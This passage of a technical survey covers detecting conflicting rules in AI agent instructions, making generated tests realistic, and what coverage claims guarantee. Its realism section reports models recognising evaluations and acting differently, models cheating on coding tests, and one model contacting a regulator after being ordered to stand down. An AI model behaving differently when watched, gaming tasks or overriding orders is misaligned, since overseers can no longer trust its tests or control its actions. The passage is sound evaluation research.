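| The whole document in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| The whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 |
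| The text of one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| The extracted rules of one section at a time | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic and authority | No | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic and authority | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Without the three-part report, the same groups of rules yielded 221 candidate conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed three. Most of the rest failed because an exception or example resolved the tension, or because some response would have obeyed both rules. The section-by-section versions found only the conflict over legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. Grouping the rules and requiring the report therefore both seem to help, although the comparison is based on very few confirmed conflicts. We can't tell what share of conflicts VeriSpec missed, because nobody knows how many the Model Spec contains.

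The report form has room for only two rules, so it could not record the conflict among R2, R3 and R4. A shop adapting the method could let the model name any number of rules and require it to explain why each is necessary.

### How firm the confirmed conflicts are

In the code example, where a user wants comments added to faulty code, the obvious way to avoid the conflict would be to leave the error in place and mention it. But according to the model's report, the guidance on transforming text forbids remarks when the user wants only the output, and the document doesn't rank the two principles.

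In another confirmed case, a developer asks a model to translate the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and return only the translation, because a program will read the output. Under one principle, the model should follow such instructions without comment when a program will use the result. Under another, it should point out false premises in a request. The model cannot point out the error without breaking the first principle. If a person were going to read the translation, that principle would not apply and the model could add a note about the error.

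Both cases depend on how one reads a few words. Under the principle that code should "typically" run, a lenient reader could treat faulty code from the user as an exception. One could also argue that the sentence about Canberra is text to translate rather than a premise of the request. The reviewers rejected both readings, and OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally.

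A third confirmed case does not meet the definition of a conflict used here. A mother describes conduct that endangers a child and asks the model to tell her she is not a bad mother. One principle permits the model to be polite to avoid worsening a person's self-image, and another forbids flattery. The model does not have to use a permission, so it can obey both principles by withholding the reassurance. The rule text may still give poor guidance on what to say to her, and it may be worth clarifying.

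This method depends on a model to read the rules and on people to judge its arguments. Those arguments are less reliable than a solver's proof, since the reviewers rejected eight of the 13. But a reviewer can check each one against a specific situation and two quoted rules. A high disagreement score gives a reviewer much less information, because it doesn't show which rules, if any, are involved.

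### Contradictions in the instructions of coding agents

Operational instructions can contain much more direct conflicts than the Model Spec does. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's first message) of three coding agents. He divided a February 2026 version of the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks and labelled each by its subject and by whether it required, forbade or advised something.

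By comparing the blocks, he found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions about the use of a to-do list tool. The general instructions required the agent to always use it, while the instructions for saving changes to code prohibited it. A human reader would probably treat the second rule as an exception to the first, but the prompt did not state that it was one. Most of the other problems were rules repeated in slightly different words, which could come into conflict if someone edited only one copy.

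According to Mason, a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model by comparing the labels, though he had to assign those labels by hand. Finding the other one required understanding what the tools do. In planning mode, the agent could not use its file-editing tools, and a general rule prohibited it from editing files through the command line. Together, these rules left it no permitted way to change a file, so they conflict with any rule that requires a change in that mode.

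Mason found a conflict in the prompt for Google's Gemini CLI that depends on how many tools a task needs. The agent had to explain each tool use in a sentence beforehand and keep its output under three lines. It can obey both rules when a task needs one tool, but Mason considers this impossible when a task needs several. That assumes the three-line limit covers the explanations as well as the final answer.

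He also gave the prompts to language models and asked them to note anything interesting, without listing problems to look for. Each model received the earlier models' notes and was not allowed to repeat their findings, so the models could not confirm one another's work. This produced 152 findings across the three prompts. In an October 2026 correction, Mason states that he recorded no verdicts on them, so nobody knows how many are real. Only three of VeriSpec's 221 unargued candidates survived review, so a long list from open-ended reading deserves little confidence.

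Agreement among several models would not remove this doubt. Mason points out that leading models may share blind spots because their training data is similar, and a conflict that they all miss would not appear on any list.

### A conflict that neither model found in the text

Mitsui's study of coding rules includes a small test of this kind of oversight. One of his 12 rules required a function to return the same type of number it receives, so a decimal input gives a decimal result. Another required an error message for invalid input, including "type violations". One function computes octagonal numbers with the formula n(3n − 2), and the recorded correct answer for n = 3.5 was 3.5 × 8.5 = 29.75.

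Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both wrote code that returned the correct result, 29.75, when their instructions contained only the first rule. When the instructions contained all 12 rules, both wrote code that rejected 3.5 as the wrong type. Removing the rule about invalid input fixed the error, but removing any one of the other ten rules did not.

Mitsui then gave each model the list of rules and asked which ones conflicted with the rule about preserving types. Neither model named the rule about invalid input in any of five attempts. The two rules share no vocabulary, which made the connection harder to see, but running the function on 3.5 exposed the conflict immediately.

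The models' answer could be a correct reading of the text, because if 3.5 is a legitimate input, it is not a type violation, and a program can obey both rules. The rules conflict only if "type violation" includes decimals, which is how both models read it when they wrote the code. A check of the text would have found the problem only by considering that reading, whereas the test case revealed it because the models acted on it. The repair is to state which inputs the second rule covers.

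Mitsui does not generalise from this one case. He also asked both models about 11 pairs of rules that he had written to contradict each other. With the same instructions, one model identified nine of the pairs and the other identified five.

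## Making generated situations realistic

A situation that a program has constructed may be nothing like what the agent will meet in use. To be realistic, it has to meet four requirements:

- It is *possible* if all its facts can be true together. No purchase is minus 5 days old.
- It is *reachable* if ordinary events can lead to it. If the shop's software refuses orders from flagged accounts, nothing leads to an order that is newer than the flag.
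- It is *likely enough to matter* if it will come up often, or if it is rare but would do great harm.
- It is *believable* if the messages and records don't give away that someone made it up.

A report of an impossible or unreachable situation is a spurious witness. An unlikely or unbelievable situation still demonstrates a real conflict. The agent cannot obey both R1 and R2 for the kettle customer, even if it suspects a test. Believability matters when testers want to know what the agent will actually do.

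### Adding environment constraints one at a time

A solver returns any values that satisfy the formulas, and nothing in R1 prevents an age of −5, which is certainly at most 30. Suppose the shop's formulas also record whether the customer has an account and when the account and the flag were created. The translator starts without environment constraints and adds one after each spurious witness. Every witness below includes a refund request and a flag:

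| Constraint just added | Next witness | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Purchase −5 days old | The sale is in the future |
| age ≥ 0 | Purchase made today, customer has no account | There is no account to flag |
| flag → account | Purchase 9 days old, account 100 days old, flag 400 days old | The flag is older than the account |
| flag age ≤ account age | Purchase 9 days old, account 400 days old, flag 2 days old | None |

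This resembles abstraction refinement, except that a person supplies each correction. Working this way keeps the list short and gives every constraint a reason.

The opposite error is a constraint so strict that it hides a real conflict. This can happen when the translator treats a common pattern as a requirement. Suppose every flagged customer who asked for a refund last year had bought the item more than 30 days earlier. If the translator turns this into flag → age > 30, the solver will report no conflict between R1 and R2, even though a flagged customer could return a kettle within 30 days of buying it.

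Two checks can expose such a constraint. The tester can compare it with logged cases, since a single genuine exception disproves it. When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the tester can also drop each environment constraint in turn and rerun the query. If a witness appears, someone who knows the shop must explain why it could never happen. In this example the witness would be the kettle customer, and nobody could explain why that case is impossible. If the shop has repaired R1 with an exception for flagged accounts, the query stays unsatisfiable whichever environment constraint the tester drops.

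*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a missing constraint led a program to generate an unintended traffic simulation. The description of overtaking required one car to start behind another in the same lane, to be in a lane to its left at some later point, and to finish ahead of it in the same lane. The program produced a run in which the slower car also moved into the left lane, behind the faster one. This matched the description, but the writer had meant the slower car to stay in its lane, so they added a line requiring this.

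RoadLogic also applies general constraints to every scenario. Some are physical, such as limits on speed. Others exclude events that happen on real roads, including collisions and cars stopping after they set off. These exclusions make sense for producing orderly traffic but could be too strict in a search for conflicts. For example, banning collisions removes every situation in which a crash is unavoidable, and driving rules may well conflict in those situations.

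### Giving a situation a history

A solver's witness describes a database at one moment, but the records in a real database result from earlier events. If the shop blocks purchases from flagged accounts, a tester who gives an account a 60-day-old flag and a 9-day-old order creates a database that the shop's software would never produce.

To avoid this, the solver can look for a history as well as a final situation:

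Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ Conflict(sₙ)

Start describes a new customer with no records. Step lists the events that can happen and what each one changes, and Conflict holds if no available action obeys all the rules. For R1 and R2, the formula has no solution with three events. With four, the solver finds a solution in which the customer opens an account, buys a kettle, receives a flag and asks for a refund. The flag cannot come before the purchase because Step forbids that order. The tester can then replay the four events through the shop's own software, which creates consistent records.

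This search is bounded, so "unsatisfiable" means only that no history of the chosen length leads to a conflict. A planner chooses the length by adding steps until it reaches its goal. RoadLogic's planner, an answer set solver, divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and chooses every car's change of speed and lane at each time step. A second program turns the plan into paths that cars can physically drive, a simulator runs them, and a monitor rejects any run that does not match the original description.

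Bartocci and colleagues generated ten simulations for each of seven descriptions, mostly within minutes, and all 70 fitted their descriptions. But the solver tended to change only the end of its previous plan, so the runs were very similar. When they varied the starting distances and other values at random, the 50 attempts per description produced much more varied runs. Some of those runs no longer fitted the description, and other attempts timed out, especially for an overtaking manoeuvre in which the slower car had to keep its lane.

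*TSC2CARLA* (Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from *Traffic Sequence Charts*, which are drawings of successive traffic scenes with an exact logical meaning. In one chart, a car and a cyclist approach a crossing, and at some moment another car hides the cyclist from the first car. The program translates the chart into an SMT formula with 11 or 13 steps of one second each. The formula limits acceleration and how sharply vehicles turn, so that a vehicle can drive from each position to the next.

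Getting different histories was harder than getting one. Borchers and colleagues asked for 2,000 solutions in each of four cases and compared three ways of making the solver vary its answers. The table gives the number of solutions with different vehicle paths out of all the solutions found:

| Case | New random seed | Exclude earlier solutions | Exclude earlier timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cyclist, 11 steps | 5 of 2,000 | 102 of 2,000 | 122 of 192 |
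| Hidden cyclist, 13 steps | 15 of 2,000 | 59 of 2,000 | 517 of 1,024 |
| Truck swerves before roadworks | 23 of 2,000 | 85 of 2,000 | 379 of 400 |
| Left turn across traffic | 9 of 2,000 | 73 of 2,000 | 1,536 of 2,000 |

In the last column, each new solution had to change when the scenes in the chart occurred, for example by hiding the cyclist a second later. The search usually ran out of new timings before reaching 2,000 solutions, but it averaged less than a second per solution. Allowing two extra steps more than quadrupled the number of different histories for the hidden cyclist, so a short bound can leave out many of them. The refund shop's solver can also list purchases 9, 10 and 11 days old as separate witnesses. The shop would learn more by requiring the next history to have its events in a different order.

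The solver can only vary what is in the formula. No generated test will contain a pedestrian unless the chart includes one, even though the chart permits anything it doesn't rule out. If the shop's formulas leave out the reviewer's working hours, no witness will be set at night.

The agent can also affect whether a situation is reachable. TSC2CARLA keeps only the tested car's start and destination and lets the car's software drive between them. If the software brakes early, the other car may never hide the cyclist, and a monitor should then class the run as inconclusive. When Borchers and colleagues ran the 517 cyclist tests with a simple driving program of their own, it missed the safety thresholds in 343 (66%) and collided in 35 of those. In the shop, testing the conflict between R3 and R4 alone requires an agent that passes on flagged cases without explanation, or a recorded history in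 which the agent has already done so.

### Estimating how often a conflict will occur

If 1 account in 200 carries a flag, 1 conversation in 10 is a refund request and half of all purchases are recent, then R1 and R2 conflict in

1/200 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/4,000

of conversations, or 25 in 100,000. The conflict among R2, R3 and R4 needs only the flag and occurs 500 times in 100,000.

A solver can use such figures to choose between witnesses. Answer set programs, for example, may contain *weak constraints*, which express preferences instead of strict requirements. The tester gives each fact with probability p a weight of −ln p, and the solver looks for the witness with the lowest total weight. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the facts are independent, this witness is the most probable one. This also keeps details that don't affect the conflict ordinary. If 90%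 of customers pay by card and 0.1% by cheque, card payment has a weight of 0.1 and cheque payment 6.9, so the solver will choose a card unless the conflict depends on a cheque.

Independence is often a bad assumption. Customers with flagged accounts may ask for refunds unusually often. If 40% of their conversations are refund requests for recent purchases, R1 and R2 conflict in 1 conversation in 500, which is eight times the earlier estimate.

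Starting from logged data preserves such connections. The tester takes a real conversation with a flagged customer whose purchase was 45 days old, changes the order date to make the purchase 9 days old, and leaves everything else alone. The fewer facts the tester changes, the more of the original pattern remains. However, the tester cannot learn from logs how often a conflict happens if it has not happened yet. If none of the last 10,000 conversations contained the conflict, its rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, because at that rate a log of this length has a 5% chance of containing no example. In a shop with a million conversations a year, that rate would produce about 300 conflicts annually.

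When a situation develops over many steps, the search itself can favour probable events. *Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It maximises

ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(xₙ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of disturbance i given what has happened before. A learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulator, gains more for probable ones, and pays a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

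To find conflicts between rules, the tester would redefine "failure" as a situation where even the best manoeuvre breaks a rule. In the earlier van example, the two driving rules conflict at any gap below 30 metres. If shorter gaps are rarer, the search will return a gap just under 30 metres rather than an extreme one of 3 metres. The search finds the single most likely example but doesn't measure the total probability of all gaps below 30 metres.

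### Why rare witnesses should stay on the list

An unlikely witness is still worth keeping when the harm is large. The home-care robot's conflict over a smoke alarm and a fallen user who refuses help may never arise in most homes, but it could lead to a death, and fixing it only requires adding another exception to a rule. It is therefore sensible to rank witnesses by probability multiplied by harm.

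Past frequency is even less useful if someone can profit from the conflict. If fraudsters learn that the agent pays when R1 and R2 conflict, they will deliberately ask for refunds on recent purchases, and last year's log will be of little use for predicting next year's cases.

Keeping every conflict gives people a longer list to review, and they can miss the serious cases in it. This is a reason to deal with probable or harmful conflicts first. The shop can store the rest with little effort and look at them again when a rule changes.

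### Turning values into messages and records

A solver might describe the kettle customer as *asked* = true, *age* = 9 and *flag* = true. To run this as a test, someone has to put each value where the agent would normally find it:

| Value | Where the agent finds it |
|---|---|
| asked = true | The customer's message, such as "The kettle leaks and I'd like my money back" |
| age = 9 | The date in the order record, compared with today's date |
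| flag = true | The account record, when the agent looks it up |

A language model can write the customer's message and invent a name, a price and a complaint, but its wording can spoil the test. If the customer writes "I bought it five weeks ago", the message contradicts the order record. "Do you give refunds?" may not count as a request. If the customer mentions the fraud flag, the agent may have nothing left to reveal, which would remove the conflict among R2, R3 and R4.

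*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a way to keep the decisive facts fixed. Its questions ask whether an operation is safe for a particular circuit board. For instance, a 9-volt supply is safe for one Arduino board, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but exceeds another's limit of 5.5 volts. A program first sets the voltage and works out the correct answer from the manufacturer's limit. A language model then writes the story and must also return a record linking every quantity to the words that state it. A second program checks this record against the fixed values. The story may include other numbers only if they respect all the board's limits, so that they cannot change the answer.

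All 300 draft questions passed this check. Another model then answered 220 of them without seeing the correct answers and agreed on 209. Human auditors kept the original answer in nine of the 11 disputed cases and removed the other two questions. The check cannot detect rules extracted wrongly from the manual. Yang and colleagues corrected 31 rules after a review. The record therefore shows that the story matches the chosen values, but those values may be wrong.

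Some of the questions come in pairs that share a story and differ in one value, such as 95% and 105% of a limit. The shop could write two messages for a flagged customer that are identical except for the age of the purchase, which is 30 days in one and 31 days in the other. R1 applies only to the 30-day-old purchase, so if the agent behaves differently, the tester knows which fact caused it.

Realism also depends on where the facts appear. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes a short scene to trigger each of five rules and merges the scenes into one text. A refund test in this style would tell the agent at the outset that the account is flagged. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts facts into the kinds of files that professionals use. For a rule about tax residency, the agent gets a spreadsheet of the days a taxpayer spent in a country. Other tests use logs,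 forms or configuration files.

RuleTrek builds a test by adding the material for one rule at a time. Each addition may require changes to dates, names or units in existing files, so experts check after every step that the files agree and that the rules still determine an answer. Only 184 of the 240 finished tests (77%) passed the first independent review, but 228 passed after one round of revisions and all 240 after a second. Since experts had already checked these tests repeatedly before the review, a team that generates records automatically should expect many inconsistencies.

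This method needs two changes before a tester can use it for conflicts. The first is to the review step, because RuleTrek's reviewers reject a test without a valid answer, whereas a conflict test must have no action that obeys every rule. The second is to check why the agent broke a rule, because scattered facts give it more ways to fail that are unrelated to the conflict. The best model in Yuan and colleagues' study scored 55% when it had to find and apply the rules itself, and in most of its failures it chose the wrong rules even though it had the relevant evidence. If the refund agent pays the kettle customer, the tester should check whether the agent had read the account record before concluding that it chose R1 over R2.

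### How well models recognise tests

A test with consistent records can still look artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes three kinds of clue that a situation is a test: a format such as multiple choice, a benchmark the model remembers from training, and a context that suggests someone is testing a particular ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, recreates tasks from real use to separate clues in the task from clues in the simulated environment. For example, a refund for a leaking kettle is an ordinary task, but a shop database with one customer and order number 12345 is suspicious.

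Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest one from each of the three companies with closed models did best, so current models can probably recognise tests even more reliably. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't show whether a model thinks about being tested while working, or acts on it.

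Evidence is mixed on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews one experiment in which inserting or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another, with open-weight models, in which such changes had little effect on the answers. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of a test, while in some other models lower awareness goes with less worrying behaviour. A tester therefore can't correct the results by assuming that every model behaves better when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared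 to recognise the evaluation.

### What realism methods gain and what they change

Many of these tests use Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools for the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make it harder for the model to recognize that it is being tested, including a filter that scores each of the auditor's moves for realism and has the auditor redo any that score too low.

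*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that drafts four possible moves at every turn. The auditor rewrites each draft twice, each time after a copy of the tested model criticises it. The copy then compares the results in pairs to pick the one that looks most like real use.

To measure the effect, they showed a copy of the tested model one test transcript and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons that the test wins, and it would be about 50% if the model could not tell them apart:

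| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The tests became more convincing, but all four models still usually picked the real conversation. Comparing transcripts in pairs is also an unreliable way to measure realism. Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness* that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, realism measured by win rate was 28 to 45 percentage points higher than in the same judge's ratings of single transcripts.

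Rewriting can also change what a test is about. GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely they followed their instructions, because GPT-5.5 rarely considered the purpose of the test in its criticisms. Its worrying behaviour also decreased, while that of the other three models increased. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute much of GPT-5.5's decrease to the absence of one combination of circumstances. In ordinary audits, it sometimes contacted a regulator after it had found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could reach nobody else. The more realistic audits never included all of these circumstances together.

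A conflict test is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on an exact combination of facts. An auditor trying to make the kettle case more natural might have a reviewer clear the account before the customer writes, which would remove the conflict. The tester can prevent this by keeping the facts that create the conflict unchanged and repeating a check like BoardSafety's after every rewrite.

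Using real materials reduces how much has to be invented. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual use. The average win rate in tests for cheating on coding tasks rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the models cheated about as often as before. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside a real coding agent's software, such as Claude Code, which raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding tests from 9% to 21%. Combining this with criticism and rewriting gave the highest win rate for every model they tried. However, when they recreated ordinary coding tasks from real sessions, the best single method still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so unusual tasks are only part of what makes tests recognizable.

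*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a logged session and lets the auditor continue it. The study compares the realism of the original and continued sessions to see whether the invented part makes the session less convincing. The shop could do the same with a real refund conversation by copying it and its records into a test system, adding a flag to the account with a plausible date and cause, and letting the agent answer the next message. The tester would have to invent only the flag and whatever follows from it, since the order, the customer's wording and the earlier exchanges would be real.

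## What a claim of coverage guarantees

A valid witness proves that a conflict exists, no matter how somebody found it. If a method finds nothing, the conclusion depends on the method:

| Method | What follows if it finds nothing | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array of strength t | The tests included every possible combination of values of any t listed factors | Conflicts that need more than t facts, or a fact not on the list |
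| Solver answering "unsatisfiable" | The formulas allow no conflict within the chosen length of history | Errors in the formulas, and longer histories |
| Search in a simulator | No scenario it ran showed a conflict | Every other scenario |
| Scenarios written by a language model | No scenario it wrote showed a conflict | Every other scenario |
| Language model reading the rules | It reported no conflict in the passages it compared | Whatever it overlooked or never compared |

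The last three methods cannot prove that a conflict is absent. A formal check can have the same limit. N-Check, for example, cannot prove the absence of conflicts in which one duty starts another. *Can You Check That?* (2026) describes a check for computer networks that can prove that two policies conflict but not that they are consistent.

### How the guarantees fail

Suppose the shop adds a rule that refunds may go only to the card the customer paid with. If a recent buyer's card has expired, the agent cannot obey both this rule and R1. A covering array with no column for the state of the card does not guarantee a test of this case, even if it has 40 columns and strength 6.

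A solver's proof is reliable only if the rules were translated accurately. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used language models to translate the description of a coding task and its tests into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It then used Lean to try to prove that no program could satisfy both. In an audit of 60 successful proofs, 52 rested on faithful translations, two on weak ones and six on translations that misrepresented the task. These errors produced false conflicts, but a mistranslation can also hide a real one, as when the refund formulas leave out the line connecting *tell* with *reveal*.

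A search that finds no conflict in short histories can also miss one that needs a longer history. The conflict between R1 and R2 takes four events to set up, so a solver limited to three will correctly return "unsatisfiable". *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a guarantee can depend on what carries over from one attempt to the next. In its example, an AI agent must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each milestone, and it fails every time. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in real use. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10, because the agent no longer needs four successes in a row.

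Progress carries over between conversations because an order or a flag stays in the shop's database. Tests that always begin with a new customer therefore provide little evidence about returning customers. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, and the tests do not check this assumption.

Finally, an agent may behave differently each time it runs the same test. If it mishandles a case one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A solver doesn't have this problem because it analyzes only the rules. When the rules really do conflict, the agent breaks one of them on every run, but a tester who checks only R2 will see a pass whenever the agent refuses the kettle customer. Mason observes that a language model given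 contradictory instructions follows one and continues, so the conflict causes no visible error.

### A bound on how often conflicts occur

Random sampling cannot show that conflicts are absent, but it can limit how common they are. If a share p of all scenarios contains a conflict, the chance that n independent scenarios contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

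1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the frequency. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula for control programs trained by trial and error. About 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a program fails at most 5% of the time. For 95% confidence, it takes 59.

Suppose the shop draws 3,000 conversations at random, checks each one for conflicts and finds none. The bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 conflicts a year if the shop has a million conversations a year. If R1 and R2 conflict in 1 conversation in 4,000, as in the earlier estimate, the sample has a 47% chance of containing no example. The bound would be correct, but the conflict would still affect about 250 customers a year.

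The bound applies only to the kind of scenario the shop sampled. If the shop drew its scenarios from last year's log, the bound does not cover fraudsters who learn of the conflict this year. If a language model wrote them, the bound limits how often conflicts occur in that model's scenarios, but conflicts may be much rarer or more common in real conversations.

### The chance of a new kind of conflict

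Once a sample has revealed some conflicts, the shop can use the *Good–Turing estimator* to estimate the probability that the next scenario will reveal a new kind of conflict. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of scenarios in the sample.

Suppose 2,000 random scenarios show the conflict among R2, R3 and R4 ten times, the one involving expired cards three times, and three other conflicts once each, in different scenarios. The estimated chance that another random scenario will show a new conflict is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This is because exactly three of the 2,000 scenarios show a conflict that none of the other 1,999 show. A new scenario is drawn the same way, so it has roughly the same chance of showing a conflict not yet seen.

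The estimate depends on how the shop defines a kind of conflict. If it groups conflicts only by the rules involved, fewer kinds will appear just once than if it also separates them by product or payment method, so the estimate will be lower. An estimate of zero means only that every kind in the sample appeared at least twice.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimator to *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Here a kind is a path through the program's code. In one test, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. *STADS* treats this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability.

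The shop could count combinations of triggered rules as kinds, which would give it an estimate even before it finds any conflict. But this estimate would not be a safe upper bound on the chance of a conflict, because a new conflict can appear in a combination the shop has already seen. For example, the dressing robot's two curtain rules can apply together many times without trouble and then conflict when the timing changes.

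### Why adaptive search breaks these estimates

Both calculations require test scenarios that are drawn independently and from the same distribution as the ones the agent will meet. An adaptive search violates both conditions because it uses earlier results to choose the next scenario. For example, a genetic search may produce 3,000 variations on one flagged account. Finding no conflict in any of them provides about as much evidence as a single independent test, rather than 3,000.

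The Good–Turing estimate can be wrong in either direction. A search that returns to its earlier finds will find each kind of conflict several times, so few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be too low. If the search rewards novelty, many kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will be too high for ordinary conversations.

Even with random scenarios, the tester must not use the results to decide when to stop. If 1% of scenarios contain a conflict, a batch of 300 has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that it contains no conflicts. A tester who keeps drawing new batches until one is clean, and ignores the rest, has about a 40% chance of getting a clean batch within ten attempts. The formula would then give a bound of 1% with far less than 95% confidence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise warn that a tester who chooses the number of tests or the pass rule after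 seeing results needs a separate calculation.

The shop can still use adaptive search to find conflicts. After repairing the rules, it should draw a new random sample of a size fixed beforehand and calculate the bound from that sample alone.

### What a sample of 150,000 pairs covers

A large number of tests can still be a small part of what is possible. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values to write their scenarios. The number of possible pairs is

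3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471

so the sample covers at most 2.7% of them, and less if any pair came up twice. If exactly ten pairs led to a serious conflict, a sample of this size would have about a 76% chance of missing all ten. There are also about 6 billion possible groups of three values, which the study did not set out to test.

A sample of 150,000 random pairs is large enough to estimate fairly precisely how often models disagree over scenarios of this kind. The study cannot list all the troublesome pairs, though, and even the pairs in the sample received only a few scenarios each.

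### When a checker stops finding new conflicts

Xie and colleagues ran VeriSpec five times on the Model Spec and report that the number of different candidates levelled off at the fifth run. That was the last run, so we don't know whether a sixth would have added more.

A sixth run would probably have found one or two new candidates. The five runs produced 17 reports, which came down to 13 candidates after four duplicates were removed, so at least nine candidates appeared just once. Each run therefore found, on average, almost two candidates that no other run found, and Good–Turing reasoning uses that average as the estimate for the next run. Some of the new candidates would probably have been false, since reviewers confirmed only five of the 13.

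Even if a hundred more runs found nothing new, this would show only that the checker had found all the conflicts it could. Every run uses the same instructions and the same groups of rules, so more runs can't reveal conflicts that this setup is unable to detect. The Model Spec's 405 rules form 27,589 pairs with equal authority. VeriSpec's 32 groups contain at most 26 rules each, which makes at most 10,400 pairs. For at least 62% of the equal-authority pairs, the model therefore never received both rules together. The rules in most of these pairs are probably unrelated, but the levelling off is no evidence about them.

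Two of the simpler checkers in the same study also ran five times, and reviewers confirmed none of their reports. Someone who had used only one of them might have concluded that the text was clean. Xie and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra and got similar findings. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one model, but it does not test the grouping.

Different tools can disagree even more. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the older program PolicyLint reported five contradictions in ten privacy policies, while the language-model setups reported an average of 31.25 in the same texts. The extra reports may not all be real contradictions, but five reports from one tool are no evidence that only five contradictions exist.

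### Measuring what a benchmark leaves out

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, try to measure the gaps in existing safety benchmarks for agents that use tools. Their method, SafeAudit, turns a benchmark into rules and looks for unsafe behaviour that those rules do not prevent:

1. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a rule that would stop the unsafe behaviour, and the researchers reduce these to a short list.
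2. Another prompt has a model list sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then write user requests that lead to them. This gives 500 new cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, they discard every case in which a judge model now considers the agent's behaviour safe.

The *uncovered rate* is the share of cases that are still unsafe at the end. Across 12 environments from three benchmarks, it ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 5.6% to 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 10.2% to 34.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. In all four environments from the AgentHarm benchmark, the rate was below 20% for each of these models, although Chen and colleagues summarise it as more than 20%.

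These results show that an agent can still act unsafely after receiving rules that deal with every case in a benchmark. But the uncovered rate has a serious weakness as a measure of the benchmark's completeness, because it also depends on how well the agent applies the rules. In the email environment, the rate was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5.

The rate also depends on the source of the new cases. In one environment, SafeAudit's cases gave GPT-4o-mini a rate of 78.0%, while cases from a model given only a description of the agent gave 22.4%. Using a different judge lowered the rate for email from 56.4% to 45.8%. The procedure also discards a case after one safe verdict, so a lucky run or a judging error can permanently remove a case that exposes a real problem. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure absolute completeness.

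The shop could adapt the idea by adding an exception for every known conflict, then generating new situations and counting those in which rules still conflict. A solver could check each situation, so the count would not depend on whether the agent follows the rules, though it would still depend on which situations the generator tends to produce.

### Failures that reduced test suites miss

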